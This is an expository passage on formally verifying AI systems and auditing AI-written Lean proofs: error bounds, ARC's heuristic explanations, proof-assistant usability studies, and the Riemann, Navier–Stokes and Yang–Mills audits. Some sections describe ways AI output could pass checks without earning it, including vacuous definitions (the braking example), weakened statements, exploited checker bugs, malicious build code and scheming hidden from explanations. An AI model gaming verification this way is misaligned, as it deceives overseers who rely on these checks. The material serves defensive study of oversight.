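The attention table is a product of four matrices. The proofs that need the least computation avoid multiplying them out and instead simplify each matrix separately, which leaves four small remainders with no pattern that the researchers could find. In the actual model these remainders mostly cancel, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so this approach in its simplest form guarantees almost nothing.

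Ten thousand errors of 0.001 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 10, which is 100 times as much. If three layers each contributed a factor of 100, the proof would have to allow for an error about a million times larger than the typical one.

For this model, multiplying out the matrices solves the problem with a modest amount of computation. Larger networks have non-linear steps such as ReLUs between the matrices, and Gross says that accounting for all the ways these can interact amounts to running every input again. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) made progress on one such case, a ReLU layer in networks that add numbers as on a clock face. According to Gross, the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron acting as one box under the curve, and the proof has to bound the error of that approximation. He was less hopeful about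 language models in the short term. In March 2025 he was four weeks into a project on a small one and expected any complete proof to give an empty guarantee, so the project measured only the part of the error that comes from gaps in the explanation.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why random errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability would not be enough to make the proofs scale. Gross has suggested retraining networks to suppress the noise, or arranging their weights more systematically so that a proof can bound it with little computation.

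### Certificates for parts of language models

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applies the language of certificates to real language models with up to about three billion weights. A transformer is a stack of blocks. For each block, BlockCert produces a replacement in a simple standard format and a file that records how far the replacement's outputs differ from the original's on a set of prompts. The file also contains digital fingerprints of the data, so anyone can rerun the comparison and confirm the numbers.

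These certificates are much weaker than Marabou's. They cover only the recorded prompts, which for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, were a set of four and a set of ten. Andric acknowledges that the certificates are empirical summaries, not proofs about all inputs. The replacement blocks are copies of the original weights, and when Andric replaced every block of TinyLlama, the model predicted text almost exactly as well as before. This result confirms that the copying worked but doesn't show what the blocks do.

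The formal part is a theorem, proved in Lean, about how errors accumulate. Suppose that replacement block i differs from the original by at most εᵢ on every input, and that block i and its replacement each magnify the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of Lᵢ. Then the error of the whole model is at most the sum of the εᵢ, each multiplied by the L values of all later blocks. For the five TinyLlama blocks that Andric lists, the proposed values of L lie between about 160,000 and 600,000. If all 21 blocks after the first had a factor of just 100,000, an error of 0.002 in the first block would contribute 2 × 10¹⁰² to the bound, whereas the largest error Andric observed was about 2. Worst-case reasoning fails to give a useful bound here for the same reason as in the small transformer. The theorem also requires its conditions to hold for every input, but they were measured on a few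 prompts.

### Explanations that nobody reads

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the 2024 experiment, has drawn a different conclusion from these difficulties. It wants formal explanations of networks but does not expect people to understand them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm uses the explanation to estimate a quantity of interest, such as the probability that the network does something catastrophic.

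ARC gives two main reasons for not requiring explanations to be human-readable. First, it believes that the structures inside networks are generally far too complex for humans to understand fully, so requiring readability would limit the method to partial explanations. Second, the practical aim is an accurate number, which can be computed without anyone reading the explanation. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying these gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

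Unlike a proof, a *heuristic argument* fills gaps with default assumptions, usually that two quantities are independent unless there is a known reason for them to be related. It can therefore handle structureless errors by assuming that they cancel as random numbers do. However, its conclusion may be false even if every step follows the rules. ARC also does not require the algorithm to verify the explanation. ARC would instead build the explanation while observing the network's training, and rely on the method being accurate on average over training runs.

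In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a simple network's average output without running it on any input. For a single ReLU whose input follows the standard bell curve, a formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For a whole network, their method carries averages, variances and higher-order statistics forward from layer to layer. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat random sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger when estimating rarer events.

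But these networks had random, untrained weights, so they had no learned behaviour to explain. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported that on small transformers, methods that looked inside the network beat simple sampling but lost to more sophisticated methods that did not look inside. An ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the organisation does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by ARC's executive director, puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10 per cent.

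Gross argues for starting with proofs because mathematicians have long agreed on what counts as a proof and how to combine proofs without assumptions about independence. This matters most if a network might be hiding something. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that a heuristic explanation would reliably include scheming, where a model behaves well while secretly pursuing other aims, because scheming contributes nothing to the performance being explained. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the organisation now had much clearer answers to most such questions. An overseer could test an estimator on events common enough to count, but would have to trust it on the very rare events it is needed for.

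Gross suggests combining the two approaches, using proofs for the parts of a network with known structure and heuristic arguments for the noise. The 2024 paper also names heuristic guarantees as a possible way around structureless errors. With either approach, the overseer can leave the long calculation to a program, but someone has to define what the resulting number measures. For ARC, this means defining a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs as good or bad, which *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the most neglected part of the agenda.

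## How proof assistants display proofs to experts and beginners

Unlike certificates and ARC's explanations, proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq are meant for human readers. The people who write them need to see at every step what is left to prove.

### What a Lean user sees

In Lean, the proof that the two-input network never outputs a negative number takes four steps. The function `max` returns the larger of two numbers, so ReLU(x) is written as `max x 0`.

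```
theorem never_negative (a b : ℝ) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
    0 ≤ max (a + b) 0 - max (a - b) 0 := by
  rw [sub_nonneg]
  apply max_le_max
  linarith
  exact le_refl 0
```

The first two lines are the statement: for all real numbers a and b, if b is not negative, then neither is the output. The name hb refers to the assumption about b. Each of the other lines is a *tactic*, a command that carries out a proof step. When the user places the cursor before the first tactic, a panel beside the code shows this goal state:

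```
a b : ℝ
hb : 0 ≤ b
⊢ 0 ≤ max (a + b) 0 - max (a - b) 0
```

The available facts are listed above the symbol ⊢, and the claim to be proved follows it. The facts stay the same throughout this proof, so the table lists only the claims that remain after each tactic.

| Tactic | What it does | Claims left to prove |
|---|---|---|
| rw [sub_nonneg] | Rewrites "0 ≤ p − q" as "q ≤ p" | max (a − b) 0 ≤ max (a + b) 0 |
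| apply max_le_max | Uses a library theorem: if p ≤ r and q ≤ s, then max p q ≤ max r s | a − b ≤ a + b; 0 ≤ 0 |
| linarith | Proves a − b ≤ a + b from hb by linear arithmetic | 0 ≤ 0 |
| exact le_refl 0 | Cites the theorem that every number is at most itself | none |

The linarith tactic looks for multipliers, much as Marabou does. Here it uses the fact 0 ≤ b with multiplier 2.

The facts include no condition on a, so a reader can see that the property holds for every camera reading. This was hard to see in the certificate for the same network.

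### Why the code is hard to read on its own

The code contains none of the claims in the table's right-hand column, so someone who reads it without running Lean has to know what max_le_max states and work out what it does to the goal. The proof also runs backwards, from the conclusion to the assumptions. In *QED in Context*, Shi, Torczon and colleagues (2025) watched 30 people using Rocq and Lean. One participant said that forward reasoning seems more natural to people but Rocq makes backward reasoning very easy. Authors can help readers by stating intermediate claims in the code with the "have" command, as in "have h : a - b ≤ a + b := by linarith".

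Running the proof shows the missing claims, but real goal states are much longer than this one. One participant had 44 lines of variables and assumptions on screen, of which only a few mattered. Another let Rocq expand definitions automatically and got goals more than 30 lines long. The display can also hide differences. A third participant tried to apply a theorem whose conclusion looked identical to the goal, but this failed because the two expressions turned true-or-false values into logical statements in different ways.

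Powerful tactics shorten the code but hide the reasoning. If there were twenty facts on the screen, a reader could not tell from the word "linarith" which of them the proof needs. One Lean user told Shi and colleagues that when they see linarith, they trust it and don't try to work out why the claim is true. The same user prefers positivity, a weaker tactic, where it works, because it signals that the reason is visible at a glance.

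### Proofs written by AI systems

In *Proofs and the tools they use*, a talk for mathematicians, Macbeth (2025) showed Lean proofs from AI research papers alongside cleaner versions. Much of one AI-written proof was irrelevant to the result. The AI systems often did not make full use of what tactics such as linarith can do by themselves.

One of the competition problems concerns whole numbers x and y with y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517. Macbeth's version uses the fact that y² is at most 517 to show that y lies between −22 and 22, and then has Lean check each case. A reader needs only those two ideas to follow the proof.

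Macbeth attributes the clutter to training that rewarded the systems for finding proofs, not for writing short or good ones. Trimming would help, but a trimmed proof can still be hard to follow. Macbeth recommends a style with few steps, each calling a standard algorithm with a precisely defined job, and describes this style as "hard to write but easy to read".

For example, one problem is to prove that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) is never negative when a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. Macbeth writes down a sum of three products, one of which is (a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)². None of the products can be negative, because any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and squares are never negative. Expanding the sum and halving it gives the original expression. Finding the sum takes ingenuity, but the reader doesn't have to repeat that work, and Lean does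 the algebra.

Macbeth picked these examples to criticise them, and they date from April 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how often current systems write badly. Length remains a problem in any style. The talk quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who in 2023 described a nightmare in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines that nobody understands. The proof of November 2026 is about 17 times as long as the one he imagined.

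### What researchers learned from watching authors

Shi and colleagues observed 15 users of each proof assistant for about an hour per person as they worked on their own projects and talked through what they were doing.

Fourteen of the 30 realised mid-proof that they should revise the specification. Two of them reached the goal "False", which nobody can prove from consistent facts, and traced it to mistakes in their statements. Another noticed that two expressions did not fit together and spent thirty minutes rewriting the statement. An overseer who receives a finished proof doesn't see these warnings. The AI agent that wrote the proof may have encountered them but may have responded by weakening the statement.

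Many other difficulties in the study affect people who write proofs but not an overseer who only reads them. Eighteen participants knew which tactic they wanted but struggled to phrase it correctly, and eleven complained about an error message. However, an overseer can't rely on having the fluency that participants showed with their own material. One participant looked briefly at a ten-line expression, called it a "big ugly thing", and concluded that it was essentially what they wanted.

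Some participants tried to make their proofs easier to read. One moved the main work of a proof into a separate block with a stated conclusion, another marked the stages of a calculation with comments, and a third split long proofs into smaller theorems that readers could understand separately. An overseer could require an AI author to do the same. However, one participant thought that the community around Lean's mathematical library prized short proofs at the expense of readable ones.

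Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Proof?*, recorded the edits of eight experts in F* and Verus, two languages for writing code together with proofs about it. The researchers identified three strategies, along with informal habits that predicted how well a task went but left no trace in the finished code. They recommend that AI proof tools draft the specification early and split the proof into explicit sub-goals. Because the final file omits so much of the process, an overseer also needs the editing history to tell whether the specification changed along the way.

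*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) studied people who used AI to translate written proofs into Lean. In a late 2025 survey, two-thirds of the 27 people who answered the relevant questions wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control when working with AI, and another 15 per cent never wanted to use it.

The researchers also gave seven people six problems with written proofs. Each participant formalised three with any AI tools they liked and three without AI. An answer counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. Access to AI raised the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 50) and had no clear effect on the time taken. Five participants did most of the formalising themselves. Another participant, who had little experience with Lean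 or mathematics, left most of it to AI and got only one problem right.

That last result suggests that an inexperienced person can't simply hand the translation to an AI system, but it comes from one participant in mid-2025, before AI coding agents became widespread. Agents now write long Lean proofs unaided, so the remaining question for an overseer is whether an inexperienced person would notice a wrong statement, which the study did not test separately.

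### Showing goals inside a program

KeY, a tool for proving that Java programs meet their specifications, normally displays goals as logical formulas. These can look unfamiliar even to the person who wrote the specification. For example, the condition 0 ≤ n may appear as n > −1, next to technical conditions that person never wrote.

In *A New Interaction Concept for Interactive and Autoactive Program Verification*, Pfeifer, Ulbrich and Drodt (2026) put the goal into the program text instead. Known facts appear as grey lines beginning with "assume", and claims left to prove appear as lines beginning with "assert", each at the point in the program where it has to hold. In one example, a program sets the entries of a list to 0 up to a given position, but the specification doesn't require this position to be inside the list. Just before the line that changes entry j, the display inserts the claim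 that j is a valid position. A Java programmer can compare this claim with the facts above it and see what is missing.

Six experts, most of them seasoned KeY users, tried the display on a program with about 40 lines of code and 50 lines of specification. They first had to find a flaw in one version using the new display, which nobody had explained to them, and then a flaw in a similar version using the old one. Everyone found both flaws. They took an average of 9.8 minutes with the new display and 11.0 with the old, and three of the six were faster with the new one. Participants already knew the program by the second task, which favoured the old display. Pfeifer and colleagues stress that six people are too few for conclusions about speed.

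Participants had to find a fault in someone else's code or specification, which is closer to an overseer's task than writing a proof is. However, the proof they were looking at had failed, and the open goal pointed towards the fault, whereas an overseer usually receives a proof that has succeeded. The new display also hides implicit conditions, such as the range of Java's integers. Participants liked this, but the proof depends on those conditions, so an overseer should be able to display them.

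### Running a proof on chosen numbers

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for students who read proofs in ordinary language. One of its theorems states that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. The written proof factors n = x² − 1 into r = x − 1 and s = x + 1, and shows that both factors are greater than 1.

An AI agent writes a Lean proof that follows the same steps and states every intermediate claim with "have". The reader then picks a value with a slider, such as x = 4. The program adds x = 4 to the facts, runs each step in Lean, and reads n = 15, r = 3 and s = 5 from the resulting goal states. It inserts these numbers into short explanations that a language model has prepared. At x = 2, r is only 1, so the interface marks the claim r > 1 as false, which shows the reader why the theorem requires x > 2. Clicking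 on a claim shows which earlier steps it relies on and which later steps use it.

The evaluation involved 16 computer science undergraduates, 15 of whom had completed a course on proofs. Each studied one pair of theorems with the interface and another pair with the written proofs and Google's chatbot Gemini. They had 15 minutes per pair. Half the theorems were about numbers that are not prime, and half were about expressions that always give a perfect square, such as n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1. Afterwards, without notes, they described a proof from each pair in their own words, answered four more questions about each pair, and put scrambled proof steps in order.

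An instructor who didn't know which tool each participant had used compared participants' descriptions two at a time. The instructor preferred the description written after using Explorable Proofs in 77.5 per cent of comparisons for the first pair of theorems and 90 per cent for the second. The table gives averages for other measures.

| Measure | Explorable Proofs | Written proof and chatbot | Statistically significant difference? |
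|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the other answers (0–3) | 2.59 | 1.67 | yes |
| Proof steps put in the right position | 59.0% | 63.9% | no |
| Feeling of success (1–7) | 6.1 | 5.3 | yes |
| Feeling of being rushed (1–7) | 2.3 | 3.1 | yes |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 3.1 | 3.6 | no |

Thirteen of the 16 participants preferred Explorable Proofs, though participants as a whole were not significantly more likely to say they would use it in future. They looked at 10.8 examples on average but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions, so the benefit may come from quick access to examples. Kambhamettu and colleagues respond that the Lean proof makes this quick access possible. The scoring may also have favoured the interface because it constantly displays formulas, and the instructor explained one choice by saying that the other answer lacked precise notation. The study did not measure what participants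 remembered later or compare either tool with reading unaided.

The method suits short proofs about numbers, but the researchers still had to revise their prompts several times for one pair of such theorems. They warn that the worst failure would be errors in the worked-out mathematics, because the formal backing could lead readers to trust it.

The prose can also be wrong even when the Lean proof is right. One of the written proofs in the study must show that a sum with alternating signs, such as x² − x + 1, is greater than 1. It argues only from the positive terms, which is not enough. The positive terms of 2² − 2³ + 1 are also at least 1, but the total is −3. The claim about x² − x + 1 is true for every x greater than 1, so Lean can accept a sound proof of it while the reader sees a faulty one. The study asked participants to understand the proofs but did not test whether they would catch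 an error.

### Translating steps into Lean and back

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) links a student's prose proof to Lean. The student types the proof or uploads a photo of it, and LeanSide splits the text into small claims, translates each into a Lean statement and tries to prove it. A language model then translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language for the student to compare with the original. This model does not see the student's text, so it cannot repeat what the student wrote. A green mark means Lean accepted the claim.

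Guo and colleagues observed 23 students from a linear algebra course, none of whom could write Lean proofs on their own. The students wrote 137 proofs, which experts on the course material broke down into 1,038 correct steps, 117 incorrect ones and four too ambiguous to judge. LeanSide changed the meaning of 2 per cent of the correct steps and 18 per cent of the incorrect ones, often because the language model fixed an error it should have left in place. If a student multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't match, for example, Lean rejected the statement as meaningless, and the language model changed it until Lean accepted it. LeanSide could then prove the new statement and mark the student's mistake green.

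Where the translation was faithful, LeanSide accepted only one incorrect step, which it had misclassified as a known fact that needed no proof. It wrongly rejected 40 of 1,020 correct steps.

Students were fairly good at judging the translations. They agreed with the experts on 87 per cent of the faithful ones and 83 per cent of the unfaithful ones. In 11 rounds of revision, they found their own mistake because the version that came back differed from what they had written. But in three cases they overlooked a wrong translation and then revised their proof needlessly. This usually happened when the step was green, because students checked steps with error messages first. LeanSide makes students confirm every translation before they submit, but most did so only after dealing with all the errors.

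Lean's level of detail caused trouble as well. Experts judged that only 61 of 97 error messages about single steps explained the mistake as a human collaborator would. Many of the others concerned details that students had taken for granted. In *Proof Interfaces for Exploratory Mathematics*, Kheterpal, Keenan and colleagues (2026) let an instructor choose how much a student may do in one step. A beginner cannot go straight from 3 + 4·4 to 19, while an expert can expand (2x − 3)(x + 4) to 2x² + 5x − 12 at once. They have tried this on worked examples but not with users.

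At the end of each LeanSide session, the researchers spent five minutes explaining the basics of Lean and asked the student to read the code for one step. Twenty of the 23 students got no additional information they needed from the code. One said, "if it were just me, I would never open the panel". Another trusted the system more because the code existed, despite learning little from it.

For the other three students, the useful part of the proof trace was the comments in the code, which explained it in ordinary language. One learned from them that a step was true only because both sides were equal to 0, and another that the prover had used the final conclusion to prove an intermediate step. An overseer would want to know both of these things, which a green mark doesn't show.

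### Authors, readers and overseers

In four of these six studies the participants wrote proofs, and nearly all the participants had training in mathematics or programming.

| Study | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 30 Rocq and Lean users | Continue their own projects |
| Jain and colleagues | 8 experts | Write proofs about programs |
| Collins and colleagues | 7 people with some Lean experience | Translate given proofs into Lean |
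| Pfeifer and colleagues | 6 verification experts | Find flaws in a given program or its specification |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | 16 students | Understand given proofs |
| Guo and colleagues | 23 students | Write and revise their own proofs |

The students who used LeanSide could recognise a wrong translation because they had written the original and knew what they meant. An overseer who writes a safety requirement in ordinary language and has an AI system formalise it is in the same position, so translating the result back should help, provided that the overseer also checks the green parts. It helps much less with the steps of an AI-written proof, since the overseer has no intentions of their own to compare them with. Experiments with robot rules have tested the separate question of how well people without training read specifications.

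An overseer can try out numbers without knowing the author's intentions. In the two-input network, they could set b to −0.1 and see which step fails, as the students did with x = 2. Setting values with a slider works for two sensor readings, but not for the thousands of pixels in a camera image.

Goal states are most useful while a proof is unfinished or failing, because they show what is missing. At the end of an accepted proof, Lean reports only that no goals remain. Because authors have no reason to deceive themselves, these displays are not designed to expose cheating by an AI system, which separate auditing tools check for.

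## Auditing AI-written proofs: Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and verified software

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians, physicists and programmers had to work out what several very large machine-written proofs had established. The proofs concern mathematics and ordinary software, but an overseer would need to make the same checks on a formal argument about an AI system. These audits show how the checks go in practice on proofs of this size.

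### What each check in Lean rules out

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four increasingly strict checks. The number a reader needs depends on whether the author is honest or might be trying to mislead. The manual groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with those whose author might be trying to mislead.

The first check is to look in the editor for the two blue check marks that appear beside a theorem when Lean accepts it. They mean that Lean could interpret the statement and that its kernel accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The theorem's own proof is therefore finished, but the proof of an earlier result it relies on may not be. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof, and a theorem that relies on an earlier "sorry" still gets its check marks.

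The command `#print axioms` finds such gaps by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Ordinary Lean proofs need at most three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one lets authors treat related objects as equal, and the third is the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept. If the list includes `sorryAx`, something remains unproved. The list also includes any axiom the proof uses that an AI system has added, such as "the network always brakes in time". The entry `Lean.trustCompiler` means that part of the proof relies on the output of a compiled program, so the reader has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

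A tool called lean4checker then reads the stored proofs and rechecks them with the kernel. This catches code that added a theorem to Lean's records without a kernel check.

None of these tools can tell whether the theorem is the one that somebody asked for. For this there is a program called Comparator, whose documentation is Lean's *Comparator*. A person writes a challenge file that contains the statement, with "sorry" where the proof should be. The AI system supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then works through these steps:

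1. It builds both files in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which code from the solution can read the computer's files but can change almost nothing outside the project's build folder.
2. It exports both as plain data, so that no code from the solution runs during the later steps.
3. It compares every definition on which the statement depends, directly or indirectly, and rejects the solution if any of them differ.
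4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
5. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through nanoda, a second kernel written independently.

Comparing definitions is necessary because Lean's notation is so flexible. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can redefine whole numbers or addition, and then prove a different statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Comparator would reject that solution even if the two theorems matched letter for letter.

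Comparator's guarantee depends on the sandbox, the kernel and the challenge file. It also depends on the user not having compiled the solution beforehand, because malicious code in the solution could have altered the challenge file during compilation. The guarantee therefore no longer holds if an overseer opens an AI system's proof in an editor before running Comparator.

### A theorem that is true for the wrong reason

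Suppose an overseer wants a proof that a car brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 25 metres away, and an AI system delivers this file:

```
def obstacleNear (distance : ℕ) : Prop :=
  distance - 25 < 0

theorem brakes_when_near (brake : ℕ → ℝ) (d : ℕ)
    (h : obstacleNear d) : 1 ≤ brake d := by
  exact absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the whole numbers from 0 upwards, `brake` gives the braking command for each distance in metres, and a command of 1 means full braking. No distance ever counts as near under the plausible-sounding definition, which requires the distance minus 25 to be negative. ℕ contains no negative numbers, so Lean gives 20 − 25 the value 0. The theorem therefore holds for every `brake`, including one that is always 0, and the proof only cites that no number in ℕ is less than 0.

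This theorem would get its blue check marks, and the list of axioms would show nothing unusual. Whether Comparator catches the mistake depends on who wrote the definition in the challenge file. If the overseer wrote `distance < 25` there, the definitions differ and Comparator rejects the solution. If the overseer copied the AI system's definition, Comparator accepts the solution.

A careful reader can find the problem immediately by trying the definition on a distance of 20. They can also notice that the statement places no condition on `brake`, so the proof cannot depend on how the network works, which is suspicious for a theorem meant to be about one particular network.

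Comparator offers less protection when the challenge leaves a definition blank for the solver to fill in. In an example from its documentation, the challenger wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver has to supply a statement called `ChallengeSolution` and prove that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. The challenger expects "True" or "False", but a solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself. The solver then only has to prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, and Lean accepts the proof. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, on every definition that a solver supplies. A challenge that let an AI system write its own definition of "safe" would need the same check.

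### Checking 17 million lines in a day

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied four criteria to Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis: the formal statement must be right, the code must compile, it must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid. The criteria come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret claims that Lean has checked a theorem. The post also recommends running tests before drawing conclusions from AI-generated code.

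The first criterion took no new work, because Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined that statement. It fits on one line: if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The exclusion of 1 would puzzle a newcomer, because the zeta function has no value there. But every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point explicitly.

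For the third criterion, volunteers wrote a file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second program, con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche after just over three minutes on 64.

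Older versions of two checkers stopped because they did not support a construction in the proof. A third checker reached its step limit on five files, which passed once Sutherland raised the limit. Neither outcome is evidence against the proof. An overseer's display needs to distinguish "rejected" from "could not process", because using the same red light for both would cause false alarms.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, whose model had helped find the proof. This overlap would have been a weakness if there had been no other audit, but dozens of other people also compiled the code and obtained the same exported file.

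Bugs in individual checkers were a reason to use so many. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who wrote con-leche, recounts that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people found a spate of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Some Lean users worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen any agent do this unless someone had explicitly asked it to. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. That proof also answers doubts about Lean's logic, which a second kernel built on the same logic cannot do.

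Not every AI-written proof has had such an audit. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to a passage from the Xena post quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who assumed that it did would have been wrong about roughly one theorem in eight.

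### Navier–Stokes: a right theorem and a different written proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in them, Quanta Magazine reported. The result means that a smooth flow can "blow up", with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time, and it resolves one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof, and many readers naturally took the Lean proof as a check on the written one.

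In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the written and Lean proofs in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, working by hand and with ChatGPT. They found places where the Lean proof establishes something different from the written one.

The main example is Lemma 8.6. It concerns a function F that repeats in two directions and a second repeating function φ whose derivative in one fixed direction equals F everywhere. The lemma uses bounds on the derivatives of F to bound the derivatives of φ. To bound the derivatives of φ up to order m, the written proof requires bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the Lean version requires them up to order m + 5.

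The extra derivative comes from a slightly different calculation. Both versions write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, and find φ by dividing each wave by a number that depends on k. This number can be close to 0, so in the worst case the division enlarges a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|. Each additional bounded derivative of F shrinks the waves by a factor of the same size. The division cancels one of these factors, so each wave contributes at most about 1/(1 + |k|)³ with four additional derivatives and 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ with five. In two dimensions such a sum is finite for any power above 2, so either calculation works.

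This mismatch looks harmless because F has derivatives of every order, so a fifth one is always available, and Lean checked the rest of its proof using the weaker estimate. Lean did not check the estimate printed in the paper, so anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere, in a case where only four derivatives have a limit, has to rely on the written argument.

A second, deeper mismatch occurs in the proof that two solutions must be identical, one step of which is an inequality involving the difference between their pressures. The paper's bound uses only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean proof takes another route, and its bound also depends on how quickly this difference varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare, so the Lean result here is not simply a weaker version of the written one.

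They also built a small example with a deliberately faulty written proof. The theorem states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw the faulty text next to the message that Lean had accepted the proof would have had good reason to believe the text.

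This happens because the AI system succeeds whenever Lean accepts its translation, whether or not the translation preserves the original reasoning. The system can keep changing the translation until Lean accepts it, and if the original contains an error, the system has to depart from the original to succeed. LeanSide's language model repaired students' mistakes in much the same way. Translating the Lean proof back into prose doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to check the second translation and compare its reasoning with the original.

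Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two different proofs. The theorem stands, but Lean's acceptance of the formal proof does not show that the written proof is correct. The researchers want written proofs of this kind to go through ordinary peer review.

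They also argue on theoretical grounds that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether a given program ever stops. No program can do that in every case. But this argument concerns the hardest possible texts, and neither it nor two examples from one long proof can show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

An AI system that submits a formal safety argument will usually supply a readable explanation too, and the overseer will be tempted to read that instead of the formal statement. This is risky because the two can differ. If a car's maximum stopping distance is 25 metres in the explanation but 30 metres in the formal theorem, the checker's approval covers only the 30-metre limit.

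### Yang–Mills: is this the theorem that OpenAI announced?

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe forces between particles, including the strong nuclear force. Its predictions agree closely with experiment, but mathematicians wanted a proof that the quantum version of the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object. That proof is one half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half is to prove the mass gap, which means that the theory's particles cannot have arbitrarily small masses.

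OpenAI's models wrote a proof of existence in ordinary language by 9 September 2026 and finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to a company announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October and gave the material to a committee of five physicists: David Gross (chair), Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The Lean proof has about a million lines and the written one 1,147 pages. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee's members as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. On 10 November they nevertheless said they were satisfied that the theorem was true.

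They could do both because Lean had already verified the steps of the proof. This left the physicists free to concentrate on two comparisons, which Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) set out in a public statement on 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They compared the definitions and problem statement in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the written one. A physicist can make the first comparison without following a million lines of proof, since it concerns only the definitions and the final theorem.

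That comparison revealed a problem with the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim. In a later statement, dated 25 November, Douglas and colleagues report that the theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

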